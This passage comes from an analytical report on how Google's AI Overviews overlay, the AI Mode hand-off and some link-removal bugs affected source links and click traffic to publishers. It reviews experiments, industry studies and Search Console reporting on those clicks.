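The overlay hides the ordinary search results, but not the AI Overview's own source links. About a week after the launch, people noticed that some AI Overviews had no source links. This was a bug, but it looked like an effect of the new design, which made the search results and source links even easier to confuse.

### The results underneath

Nobody disputes that the overlay covers the ordinary results until the searcher closes it. It harms some sites more than others, because the source links and the ordinary results only partly overlap. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from the spring, found that nearly 30 percent of the sites that AI Overviews cite don't appear on the first page of ordinary results. Suppose the AI Overview about lawn weeds cites six sites, and four of them are also among the ten ordinary results. While the overlay is open,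 those four still have a visible link, but the other six ordinary results don't. The two cited sites that aren't on the first page may even gain, because the ordinary results don't compete with them on that screen.

### The source links inside the overlay

The complaint that the new button skips source links was true of the test version Search Engine Roundtable reported in October 2025, but not of the launched version, which opens the full AI Overview.

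It's less clear whether the overlay shows as many source links as the old expanded summary did. The launch reports describe a full overview, which suggests it does, but they don't give a count. Before tapping "Show more", phone users could already open a list of links from the small site icons at the upper right of the summary, according to Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*.

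Google promised "prominent links" at the launch, as it had in April 2025, when it told reporters that AI Overviews "continue to have prominent links out to the web". The launch post doesn't say how many links there will be, how large they will be or where they will appear on the screen, so it would be hard to show that Google had broken the promise. On a generous reading, the overlay keeps it, because the source links are the only way from that screen to another website. But the promise covers only the sites Google cites, and most of the sites that lose out to the overlay aren't cited.

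### The summaries with no links

On 4 February, eight days after the launch, the SEO consultant Lily Ray posted screenshots on X of AI Overviews without citations or links. Rajan Patel of Google replied within hours that "this is a bug and we're working on a fix", according to Barry Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Schwartz added that the bug wasn't affecting everyone or every search, and posted an AI Overview of his own that still had links.

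Google doesn't seem to have announced a fix for the bug. SE Ranking, a company that sells SEO software, was still waiting for one on 11 February. By June, Search Engine Roundtable's running list of its posts about Google bugs had no entry reporting a repair. That is weak evidence that the bug persisted, since trade sites report faults more readily than repairs. Google probably fixed it quietly, because the people who study these pages every day would have kept complaining if many AI Overviews had gone without sources for months.

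They did complain about other link bugs. In April, Ray found that AI Mode was replacing the titles of cited pages with just a person's name, linked to a page mentioning them. Patel confirmed that this was also a bug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Fix AI Mode Bug Where It Changes Title Links* (2026).

A more serious case followed in September, when a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, began answering some questions in AI Mode with few or no citations. Gagan Ghotra posted a series of broad searches, the kind people make when they start researching a subject, and none of the answers had a link. Robby Stein of Google replied on 4 September that this "isn't working as intended" and promised a fix soon, but gave no date (Fernandez, 2026, *AI Mode on Gemini 3.8 Flash is showing fewer citations*).

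DesignRush, a marketing news site, said Google was both cutting links on purpose and breaking them by accident. The bugs are poor evidence of a plan, because Google admitted each one quickly and said it would restore the links. But in all three cases, people outside Google pointed out the bug on X before Google acknowledged it, so Google's own checks either didn't catch the missing links or didn't stop the release.

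### SE Ranking's count

The most detailed figures on the missing links come from SE Ranking. Khromova (2026), in *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews*, compared Google's answers to the same 100,000 US searches on 5 January and 29 January, two days after the launch. The searches were divided equally among 20 subject areas, including healthcare, travel, and news and politics.

| | 5 January | 29 January |
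|---|---|---|
| Searches that showed an AI Overview | 60.85% | 55.21% |
| AI Overviews with no block of source links | 0.11% | 10.63% |
| Average number of sources, where there were any | 11.55 | 12.1 |
| Of the AI Overviews with sources: 1 to 5 sources | 6.07% | 12.63% |
| 6 to 10 sources | 46.15% | 38.63% |
| 11 to 15 sources | 30.75% | 19.49% |
| 16 to 20 sources | 8.46% | 15.32% |
| More than 20 sources | 8.57% | 13.94% |

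On 5 January, about 61 in every 100 searches brought up an AI Overview, and almost all of those Overviews had sources. On 29 January, about 55 in every 100 searches brought one up, and six of those 55 Overviews had no sources.

The average number of sources still rose, because it leaves out summaries that had none and because long lists of sources became more common. Multiplying the average by the number of summaries gives a better idea of what websites lost. That total fell about 15 percent, from roughly 700,000 source links to roughly 600,000. It fell partly because Google showed fewer AI Overviews, which publishers wouldn't mind, since the ordinary results then start higher up the page.

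In Khromova's figures, the number of sources per summary spread out in both directions, but the change was milder than the split she describes, with many summaries citing very few sources and a smaller group citing a lot. Among the summaries with sources, the share with ten or fewer hardly moved, from 52 to 51 percent, and six to ten was still the most common range.

Khromova found that 46.3 percent of the sites cited on 5 January (41,336 of 89,262) had disappeared from the source links by 29 January. But 30,267 sites appeared for the first time, so on these numbers the pool of cited sites shrank by about 12 percent (Khromova puts it at 14). Nearly all the sites that disappeared were ones Google had rarely cited. Only one was among the 500 most cited, while about half of the sites with one or two citations dropped out.

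A site cited only once in 100,000 searches drops out of the data if Google changes one link in one answer, so some turnover must happen all the time. To tell whether 46.3 percent is abnormal, as Khromova says, one would need the same figure for a period when Google changed little. SE Ranking had also collected data in November and December, but Khromova doesn't report how many sites came and went between those dates.

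Citations also became somewhat more concentrated. Khromova measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each site's share of citations and so is higher when a few sites have large shares. The index rose from 1.0 to 1.22, apparently on a scale where 100 means one site has every citation. She reported the pattern in "nearly every niche", but the index fell in five of the 20, including healthcare and travel.

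Khromova tracked 33 large media outlets, including the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times*, and found that their combined share of citations barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.14 percent. Since there were fewer citations overall, they probably still lost around 15 percent of their links. Their combined share was already small before any bug, at about one source link in 46.

### What the count leaves out

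SE Ranking's study did not measure the overlay. It counted only the links in the bar to the right of an AI Overview, which is how Google lays out the page on a computer, and the January change to the button affected only phones. People who cite the study as evidence that the new button hides sources are relying on desktop data.

Khromova also left out inline links, which appear within the text of the answer. Some of the 10.63 percent of summaries without a source block may still have had one or two, though Ray's screenshots show that others had none.

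Khromova also could not separate the effect of the bug from that of Gemini 3, as she says several times. The dates make this even harder, because she writes that SE Ranking collected the second set of data when Google had acknowledged the bug, but Patel's reply came six days after the collection. The bug may well have started with the launch and gone unnoticed for a week, which would fit the jump from almost zero. It's also possible that the model was already citing less and the bug added to the effect. The January baseline isn't clean either, because Google had been using Gemini 3 for its most difficult questions since November.

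SE Ranking has a commercial interest in the subject, since worry about AI answers helps sell SEO software. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and Khromova put the main caveats near the top of her article. The headline figure of one in ten is a sound description of what appeared in the side bar on one day, but it is weak evidence about the months that followed. She promised to repeat the measurement once Google had fixed the bug, which would have shown how much of the change was permanent. The promise was still in the article in July, and SE Ranking doesn't appear to have published a follow-up.

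### Google's changes to links in 2026

Meanwhile, Google was making links easier to see. In February, Stein announced that moving the pointer over a group of links on a computer would open a pop-up with each site's name, icon and a short description. Google also introduced clearer link icons on computers and phones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs*. Ray, who had posted about the missing links earlier that month, was "REALLY hoping it sticks".

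The preview cards didn't help the people most affected by the overlay, because the cards require a mouse pointer and only phones had the overlay at that time. Phone users did get the new icons.

On 6 May Google announced five more link features, which PPC Land (2026) described as a deliberate effort to make AI answers easier to navigate. One adds a section for exploring "new angles" at the end of many answers. Others put links next to the statements they support, or bring in first-hand accounts from public discussions. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* pointed out that Google didn't add new reporting on clicks for publishers.

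On 15 October, as part of the update that Budaraju announced, Google said it would show more inline links in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also added thumbnails, expanded its carousels for developing stories to more regions and languages, and began testing clickable publisher names in video results, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reported that the inline links would move higher in the answer. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, wrote that Google had done this "for the umpteenth time" and that its efforts to drive clicks seemed to keep failing. Whether people click on a link is a separate matter from whether they can see it, though.

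Independent counts of the links conflict, even when they come from the same company. Peec AI, which analyses AI search results, reported in September that the share of AI Overviews with external links in the answer had jumped from almost zero to more than 25 percent. Schwartz (2026) reported the finding in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* but said it didn't "feel" right to him. He published it because it contradicted what he usually reports, and he disclosed a small investment in Peec AI.

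Two months later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* that Peec AI had found links appearing lower in the text. On 21 September, the first inline link came in the opening third of the text in 76.8 percent of AI Overviews, but by 20 November that share had fallen to 51.8 percent. It dropped noticeably around 9 October and again around 30 October, two weeks after Google had said that links would move up.

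The two Peec AI findings are hard to reconcile, so this may not be the broken promise it looks like. If only about a quarter of AI Overviews had an external link in the answer in late September, three quarters of them can't have had one in the first third. The later figure may cover only summaries that contain inline links, or it may include links to Google's own pages. If it covers only summaries with inline links, Google could have lowered the percentage by adding links near the end of answers that used to have none. Peec AI's numbers show that the first link now tends to come later, but not that Google moved existing links down.

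More links also don't guarantee that the site that did the original reporting gets one. Waugh (2025), in *Google AI Mode is undermining original journalism*, asked AI Mode about fake experts in the news, a story that Press Gazette had investigated. The answer linked to three less detailed follow-ups by other publishers but not to Press Gazette. This was only one question put to an early version, but making links more prominent doesn't help a publisher that the answer leaves out.

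### Links that lead back to Google

Some links in an AI Overview start a new Google search instead of leading to another website. Google began adding these links, which appear as underlined words in the summaries, in the spring of 2025. Search Engine Land explained that links to publishers were in a side panel, which opened when readers clicked small icons in the same text. Google compared the underlined words to its long-standing "People also search for" feature and said its testing showed that people found them helpful. Schwartz thought the underlined links sent a "horrible message", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025).

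9to5Google published an extreme example, a fairly short summary with 31 links to Google searches and seven to other websites. SE Ranking examined 141,507 AI Overviews from five US states and found links to Google's own results in 43.42 percent of them, Search Engine Journal reported. Anyone who counts links to judge how generous Google is therefore has to check where they go. A link to Google's results may eventually help a searcher find a website, but it first opens another page of results, quite possibly with another AI Overview at the top.

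By September 2026, the mix of links in AI Overviews had become more complicated. *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had described several kinds of link display, and that these led to different destinations. Three days earlier, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) had described "normal looking links" at the bottom of the summary that suggest a follow-up question and open AI Mode.

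These links weaken one of Google's main defences of the hand-off, which is that people have to choose to enter AI Mode. Typing a question into a box is clearly a choice, but searchers who tap what looks like a link to a website may expect to open that website. The wording of the suggested question may warn some of them.

Even an ordinary source link can keep the searcher with Google. YouTube, which Google owns, was the most cited site in SE Ranking's January data, with 9.4 percent of all citations, more than four times the share of the 33 media outlets combined. Video creators may welcome those visits, but a publisher with a website gets nothing from them.

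## How much could the change reduce clicks?

AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites by about 40 percent, according to the best experiment so far. No published study seems to have measured how much more clicks fall when Google sends follow-up questions into AI Mode. The click figures that Google began giving site owners in December 2026 don't isolate this effect, because they combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in one report, according to Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. But the extra loss depends mainly on how many people tap "Show more" and how often they click afterwards, and there is some evidence about both.

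### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. In January and early February 2026, each participant had an extension installed in Chrome on their computer for two weeks. For 396 people, picked at random, the extension only recorded their searches and clicks. For another 374, it also removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

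Google had an AI Overview for about 41 percent of the searches. According to PPC Land's report on the June revision of the paper, outside clicks on those searches fell 39.8 percent, from 0.62 per search when the extension hid the summary to 0.37 when people could see it. The share of zero-click searches rose from 54 to 73 percent. When Google had no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the summaries almost certainly caused the difference.

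Nearly all of the lost clicks came from searches where the AI Overview was at the top of the page, which is where Google usually puts it. Summaries lower down made no measurable difference to clicks. But Google chooses the position, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of searches that get a lower summary.

Most searches had no AI Overview, so the loss across all searches was smaller. In the April draft of the paper, searches averaged 0.64 clicks to outside sites with the summaries hidden and 0.52 with them showing, a fall of about 19 percent.

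The participants didn't seem to miss the summaries. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 and gave almost identical marks for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. More than 95 percent said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

The experiment covered only computers, and the January change affected only phones, so the hand-off can't have influenced the main result. Google also switched all AI Overviews to Gemini 3 partway through the experiment, so the 40 percent figure is an average over summaries from more than one model. Phone users and people who don't take paid online surveys may behave differently from the participants.

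### Wikipedia and Reddit

Two other studies used natural experiments that Google created unintentionally. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the uneven launch of AI Overviews, which Google began showing to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. They compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and made the same comparison with about 530,000 French articles. From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German versions and 4.82 percent relative to the French. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

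That is far below 40 percent, but many of the readers in the data never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, the data include other search engines, and Google showed AI Overviews for only some searches. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their search visits would have dropped by roughly 12 to 14 percent.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan revised the paper in October 2026. Other researchers still quote an earlier estimate of about 15 percent, three times the current one. A change that large suggests that the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method, though the estimate has always been a loss.

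On Reddit, by contrast, AI Overviews increased commenting, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). The researchers compared Reddit's sexually explicit communities, which Google includes in ordinary results but doesn't let AI Overviews cite, with the site's other communities, 105,012 in all. After AI Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12 percent relative to the explicit ones. The gain was more than twice as large in communities where people trade opinions and experiences as in those focused on facts.

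Zhang and colleagues explain this with an old distinction from economics. A summary can replace a page that answers "What is the capital of France?", but someone who wonders what it's like to live in Paris may click through to a cited Reddit thread to read the whole discussion. The researchers counted comments rather than clicks, so the link to traffic is indirect. The result is also fragile, since their own checks show it would lose statistical significance if the two kinds of community had been diverging for other reasons by even a fairly small amount.

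Zhang and colleagues also found that Reddit's gain shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, and that by November it was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that people who can ask the AI follow-up questions need Reddit's discussions less. If so, moving people from a summary into a conversation would take away the visits that the summary had brought to sites like Reddit.

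But very few searches went through AI Mode at that time. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put its share at 0.34 percent of US searches as late as the first four months of 2026. It seems unlikely that a feature with so little use could have erased a 12 percent gain in comments. Something else probably changed on Reddit or in Google's results that autumn, and AI Mode may have contributed a little.

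### Industry figures

Most of the numbers publishers and marketers quote come from observational comparisons. Pew Research Center published one of the earliest, based on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to search pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to search pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

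Google said that Pew had used a flawed method and a skewed set of searches. The second complaint had some merit, because AI Overviews tend to appear for long queries and questions, and people might click on fewer results for those anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, controlled for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people, and the gap in clicks remained. However, Pew collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

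The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a steeper fall of 61 percent in the click-through rate on searches with an AI Overview, across 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025. But the click-through rate can drop while visits hold steady. According to WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like*, the rate halved from 2.52 to 1.21 percent in one month of Seer's later data because impressions had jumped, while clicks barely moved from about 400,000. Clicks did fall in November 2025, to about 302,000. The rate recovered in early 2026, though Seer had predicted that it would keep falling.

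Seer also found that a company gets more clicks on searches where the AI Overview cites it. Tracy McDonald, who led the study, said this doesn't prove that the citations cause the extra clicks, since Google may tend to cite the stronger brands in the study.

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, gave the most alarming figure, a fall in click-through rate of up to 89 percent. That is its worst case and may describe a single kind of search, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the average loss at the Daily Mail, let alone at other publishers.

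SparkToro used a panel run by the analytics company Similarweb to estimate that 68.01 percent of US Google searches overall ended without a click between January and April 2026, up from 60.45 percent in 2024. SparkToro counts a click on Google's own services, such as YouTube or Maps, as a click, so the share of searches that sent nobody to an outside website must be higher. But the 2024 figure came from a different panel, so part of the rise may be due to differences between the two groups of people. The 2026 data also leave out Google's phone app. SparkToro sells audience research to marketers and its founder is publishing a book called *Zero Click Marketing*, so it has a reason to stress the trend.

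None of this shows that AI Overviews caused the whole decline. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews did not exist outside Google's tests for two of those three years. Google also changed its rankings in that time, and some people began asking chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of searching.

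### Google's reply

Google gave its fullest answer to such figures on 6 August 2025, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that total clicks from Google's ordinary results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She said people were searching more, asking longer and more complex questions, and seeing more links on the page than before. She also said that the average click had become more valuable and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year earlier. She defined a quality click as one after which the person doesn't quickly return to Google.

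Reid accepted that some searches now end with the AI answer, such as "when is the next full moon". She also accepted that some sites were losing visitors while others, especially forums, videos, podcasts and sites with first-hand accounts, were gaining them. She called outside reports of dramatic overall declines inaccurate and said they often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses that predated the AI features.

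Reid's post includes no data to support this, so outsiders can't check any of it. The post omits the number of clicks and searches, the countries covered, and how quickly someone must return to the search results for a click not to count as a quality one.

The experiment's results are still compatible with stable total clicks if people searched more. They would have to search about 23 percent more to offset a 19 percent fall in clicks per search. The rise of over 10 percent that Reid reported earlier for some kinds of search wouldn't be enough alone, but Google may also have gained searches for other reasons. In the experiment, people who saw the summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, roughly five more than those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, but the margin of error also allows for Reid's 10 percent.

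A stable click total is also weak evidence of how many clicks websites lost to AI Overviews. If the number of searches was growing anyway, clicks would have grown with it, so a flat total would mean websites got fewer clicks than they otherwise would have.

The claim about quality has fared worse. If the summaries mostly put off people who would have left a site at once, the remaining visitors should leave less quickly and stay longer. In an article about their revised results, Agarwal and Sen report no difference between the groups in how often people bounced straight back or how long they stayed on a page. Google could still be right, because its data are far larger than theirs and cover phones, but it would need to publish those data to show it.

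Google has since said that its AI features alone send billions of clicks a week, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*. Site owners had no click figures of their own to compare with this at the time. They got some in December, and Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that click-through rates varied widely from site to site.

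### Reference, news and shopping sites

The loss depends on what people come to a site for. In Agarwal and Sen's revised results, searches for information, 71 percent of the total, lost 0.26 clicks each when an AI Overview appeared. The researchers found no clear effect on searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but they had fewer of these to study.

Reference sites are therefore the most at risk of losing clicks. Someone who wants a date or a definition has little reason to open the source page once it appears in the summary. Much the same is true of a how-to page about lawn weeds, unless the reader needs photographs to tell weeds apart.

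News sites have lost traffic too, although breaking news partly protects them. Similarweb counted more than 2.3 billion monthly visits from search to news sites at the peak in mid-2024 and under 1.7 billion later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb*. Measuring from a peak makes the fall look larger, and mid-2024 was a busy time for news. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a smaller drop from a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, in which the median member's visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10 percent lower than a year earlier.

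A shop is in a better position, because people can't buy a product from a summary. Shops still lose clicks to other parts of the results page. Solis studied searches for headphones, jeans, greeting cards and online games between January 2025 and January 2026, and thought that advertisements and other features Google had added to the results might have taken more clicks from ordinary links than AI Overviews had. A site that reviews headphones but doesn't sell them is at greater risk, because the AI answer can compare them.

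### How often do people click in AI Mode?

Once people have followed the hand-off into AI Mode, they seem to click on outside websites only rarely.

Semrush found that 92 to 94 percent of AI Mode sessions ended without a visit to an outside site, according to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) put outside clicks at under about 3 percent in data from May to August 2025. People who clicked through from AI Mode also looked at fewer pages and left sooner than visitors from ordinary search, the opposite of what Google's claim about quality would suggest. Both datasets come from people who had opened AI Mode on purpose.

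Indig and Johnson (2025), in *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals*, watched 37 people carry out seven tasks in AI Mode on computers. In 77.6 percent of the roughly 250 sessions, the person didn't visit any outside site. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because two of the tasks told people to put a product in a shopping basket, and those two produced about two thirds of all the clicks. Indig (2026), in *Users behave differently in AI Overviews vs. AI Mode*, reports a later study of 185 expensive or important purchases, in which people clicked on nothing in 64 percent of AI Mode tasks.

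Indig's article also describes how people scrolled through ordinary results pages in about 846,000 US search sessions. Among people who scrolled back up at all, nearly half of the typical person's scrolling was upward on pages with an AI Overview, compared with 27 percent on pages without one. Indig takes this as a sign that people are comparing the summary with the results. The overlay now makes that comparison harder on a phone.

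The only direct comparison comes from the third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, whom the extension sent to AI Mode. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people using Google normally. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because many people in the group dropped out or installed other extensions to escape AI Mode. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction at 2.9 out of 5.

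The comparison may also understate the loss, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, but counted each ordinary search separately. On the other hand, people using Google normally made only 0.37 clicks per search that showed an AI Overview, almost the same as the AI Mode figure. But the AI Mode figure covers every kind of search, including searches for a particular website, where people click a lot. Nobody has published how often people click in AI Mode on the searches that would otherwise have shown an AI Overview, which is the figure that matters most here.

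### How many people tap "Show more"?

The best-known answer, 88 percent, comes from *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, published in May 2025 by Kevin Indig's SEO newsletter, Growth Memo. The researchers recorded the screens of about 70 people, 42 of them on phones, as they did eight set tasks and talked through what they were doing. Six of the tasks brought up an AI Overview.

The 88 percent is a share of participants, not of searches, so it may well include people who tapped the button in only one of the six tasks. Participants were also paid to search carefully and explain themselves, which probably made them more thorough than they are in everyday searches. Even so, the typical participant stopped about 30 percent of the way down the summary.

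The study is also not a good guide to how much AI Overviews reduce clicks. In its summary, outside clicks fall by two thirds on computers and almost half on phones, but in its closing advice they fall by roughly half on computers and a third on phones.

No figure for everyday searching seems to be public, but SparkToro's data give some idea of how often people reach AI Mode. SparkToro found that 0.34 percent of all searches led to AI Mode and at least 20 percent showed an AI Overview. Even if every visit to AI Mode had started from an AI Overview, fewer than 2 in 100 searches with an AI Overview would have led there. The 0.34 percent average includes the weeks before the launch and searches on computers, which didn't yet have the new design, and SparkToro doesn't say whether it counted questions typed into the overlay. The share has surely grown since. Google said in May that AI Mode queries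 were more than doubling every quarter, and three doublings would bring the share to nearly 3 percent of all searches.

### A hypothetical 1,000 searches

Suppose 1,000 phone searches each bring up an AI Overview. Let S be the share in which the person taps "Show more", c0 the number of clicks to outside websites per tapped search under the old design, and c1 the number under the new one. Websites would then lose 1,000 × S × (c0 − c1) clicks under the new design.

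We set c0 at 0.37 clicks per search, the figure from the experiment, assuming that people who tap the button click as often as those who don't. The 1,000 searches then brought websites 370 clicks before the change. We use two values for c1. If everyone who taps "Show more" behaves like the AI Mode group and clicks about a third less, c1 is 0.25. If most people just read the summary and close the overlay, clicks might fall by closer to a tenth, which makes c1 about 0.33. S ranges from an assumed 5 percent to the 88 percent from the usability study.

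| | c1 = 0.25 | c1 = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 88% | 106 clicks lost (29% of 370) | 35 clicks lost (10%) |
| S = 5% | 6 clicks lost (2%) | 2 clicks lost (under 1%) |

The loss could range from trivial to more than a quarter. The largest figure is very probably too high, because it assumes that almost every search ends in a tap and that every tap leads to something like an AI Mode conversation. SparkToro's data suggest that few did in the first months. Websites could even gain if the overlay's source links attract people who used to scroll past them, which would make c1 higher than c0. In the usability study, 19 percent of phone users clicked on a source link or its icon in a summary, though that too was under the old design.

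The example also leaves out the searches that a follow-up question replaces, which was EMARKETER's main worry. Suppose that one in five people who tapped the old button went on to run another search with an AI Overview, and that they now ask AI Mode instead. Counting the clicks from that second search raises c0 by about 0.07. With c1 unchanged, the loss grows by about 65 clicks at the high value of S and by about 4 at the low one. The result would therefore support Jith's warning if people used the button heavily, and Adams's milder forecast if they used it lightly.

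Google presumably knows S, c0 and c1, since it ran the new button alongside the old one for months before the launch, but it hasn't published them.

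## What can publishers see in their own traffic figures?

When Google changed the "Show more" button in January 2026, publishers could see their total clicks from Google Search, but not how many came from AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google began reporting those clicks ten months later, on 1 December, but it still combines the two features in one figure.

### One total for every kind of search

Publishers were already complaining about the lack of separate figures before AI Mode existed outside Google's tests. In March 2025, Digiday interviewed seven media executives for *Publishers don’t really know how Google AI Overviews is impacting their referral*. Three had noticed no effect from AI Overviews on their traffic. One executive wanted Google to share its data but was "not sure we will like what we see". Josh Jaffe, a consultant, had a client whose search traffic had fallen by more than half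 since the summaries launched. Neither he nor the three executives could show how the summaries had affected traffic, because Google combined clicks on their source links with all other clicks.

On 17 June 2025, Google confirmed that clicks and impressions in AI Mode counted towards a site's totals in Search Console, according to PPC Land's *google ai mode now counts toward search console totals*. Google did not give separate figures for AI Mode, and said it would treat each follow-up question there as a new search.

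Search Console doesn't mark a query as a follow-up, as GSQi's *How Google’s AI Mode Is Tracked In Google Search Console* pointed out. If someone reads an AI Overview about lawn weeds, types "Is it safe for dogs?" into the follow-up box and follows a link in AI Mode to a gardening site, the site's owner sees one impression and one click for that query, as if the person had typed it into the ordinary search bar.

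Publishers can recognise some follow-ups by their wording. A site owner named Anastasia Kourou was puzzled to find "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing" among her search queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports*. John Mueller of Google replied with a link to the rule about AI Mode. People rarely type "yes go on" into a search engine unless it has just asked them something. But most follow-ups look like ordinary searches, and even the recognisable ones don't show whether the conversation began in an AI Overview or in AI Mode's own tab.

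After 27 January, publishers could at best compare their total clicks from phones before and after the change, but that comparison would also reflect the switch to Gemini 3, the season and the news. The averages were even less useful. According to GSQi, each follow-up question creates new impressions, and the links in each new answer start again from position one. A site's impressions could therefore have risen, its average position improved and its click-through rate fallen without the site gaining or losing any readers.

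### Separate reports, without clicks

On 3 June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced two reports, one for AI features in Search and one for AI features in Discover, Google's feed of articles for phones. Google first released them to a limited number of sites. The reports showed only impressions, which site owners could sort by page, country, date and device type.

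Google released the device breakdown two weeks after it extended the AI Mode hand-off from phones to computers. The breakdown would have been most useful between January and May, when only phones had the hand-off and publishers could have used computer traffic as a comparison.

Google began testing its opt-out control at the same time. Search Engine Journal reported that Natalie Arney, an SEO consultant, called the control "the exit door" and wrote that the reports showed "what it would cost to walk through it". But impressions alone couldn't show how many readers a publisher would lose by opting out, because a page that appears 10,000 times in AI answers might get 500 readers from them or none.

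The impressions are also easy to misread. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, two links to the same site in one AI answer add only one impression to the site's total, although the page-by-page table counts each page. AI impressions also count toward the overall total, where a page that appears both as a source link and as an ordinary result gets a single impression, according to PPC Land's *googles sneaky trick with duplicate links*.

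A site owner can't measure how the ordinary links are performing by subtracting the AI report from the overall report. If a gardening page appears among the ordinary results 1,000 times, and 400 of those times it is also a source link, the overall report shows 1,000 impressions and the AI report shows 400. Subtracting leaves 600, but the ordinary link appeared 1,000 times.

### Clicks from December

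Google added clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports on 1 December. It now counts the times a searcher "clicked to your site from a generative AI feature", according to the help page reproduced in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

With this figure, publishers can answer a question they had been asking for two years, but they can't isolate the effect of the January change. A click on a source link in the "Show more" overlay presumably counts toward the same total as a click in AI Mode after a follow-up question. If people moved from one to the other, the total might not change. If a searcher closes the overlay and clicks an ordinary result, the AI figures don't include that click.

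Google also announced "query groups", which sort searches into topics. It won't list the individual searches in each group because, it says, so many are unique that listing them would compromise people's privacy. Phrases like "yes go on" are therefore visible only in the main report.

Another uncertainty, mainly for news sites, is whether the AI report includes Top Stories, a row of headlines that can appear in an AI Overview. Wilson-Beales found nothing about this in Google's help pages. Readers may click on these headlines far more often than on source links, so if the report includes them, they may explain a newspaper's healthy click-through rate from AI features. He also noted that outside software can't collect the figures through its usual connection to Search Console, so publishers have to read them there or export them by hand.

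### Half of sites

When Google released the new figures, Loew (2026) wrote for the company in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* that 50 percent of sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz said he chuckled when he read the claim.

The claim may well be true, but it is modest. If half of these sites do better in AI features, the other half do the same or worse. A hobby blog also counts as much as the BBC, because the claim is based on the number of sites, not the number of readers.

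The comparison also favours AI features because Google counts impressions for ordinary links even when users don't scroll to them, but counts source links only when they come into view. Suppose 1,000 people open a results page with an ordinary link to a gardening page far down it. Only 300 scroll far enough to see the link, and six of them click. Google counts all 1,000 impressions and reports a click-through rate of 0.6 percent. Another 300 people see a source link to the same gardening page in an AI Overview, and three click, which Google reports as 1 percent. The source link has the higher reported rate, although people who saw the ordinary link were twice as likely to click.

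AI Overviews have also lowered the overall click rate that Google compares source links with, so a source link can exceed that rate even if few people click it.

### What site owners found

In one of the first outside checks, Schwartz found that click-through rates varied widely across ten sites, from 0.09 to 4.74 percent, with half below 1 percent. Together, the sites had about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 clicks, a rate of 0.15 percent, but one site had 92.8 percent of the impressions. Its rate works out to about 0.11 percent, compared with about 0.66 percent for the other nine combined.

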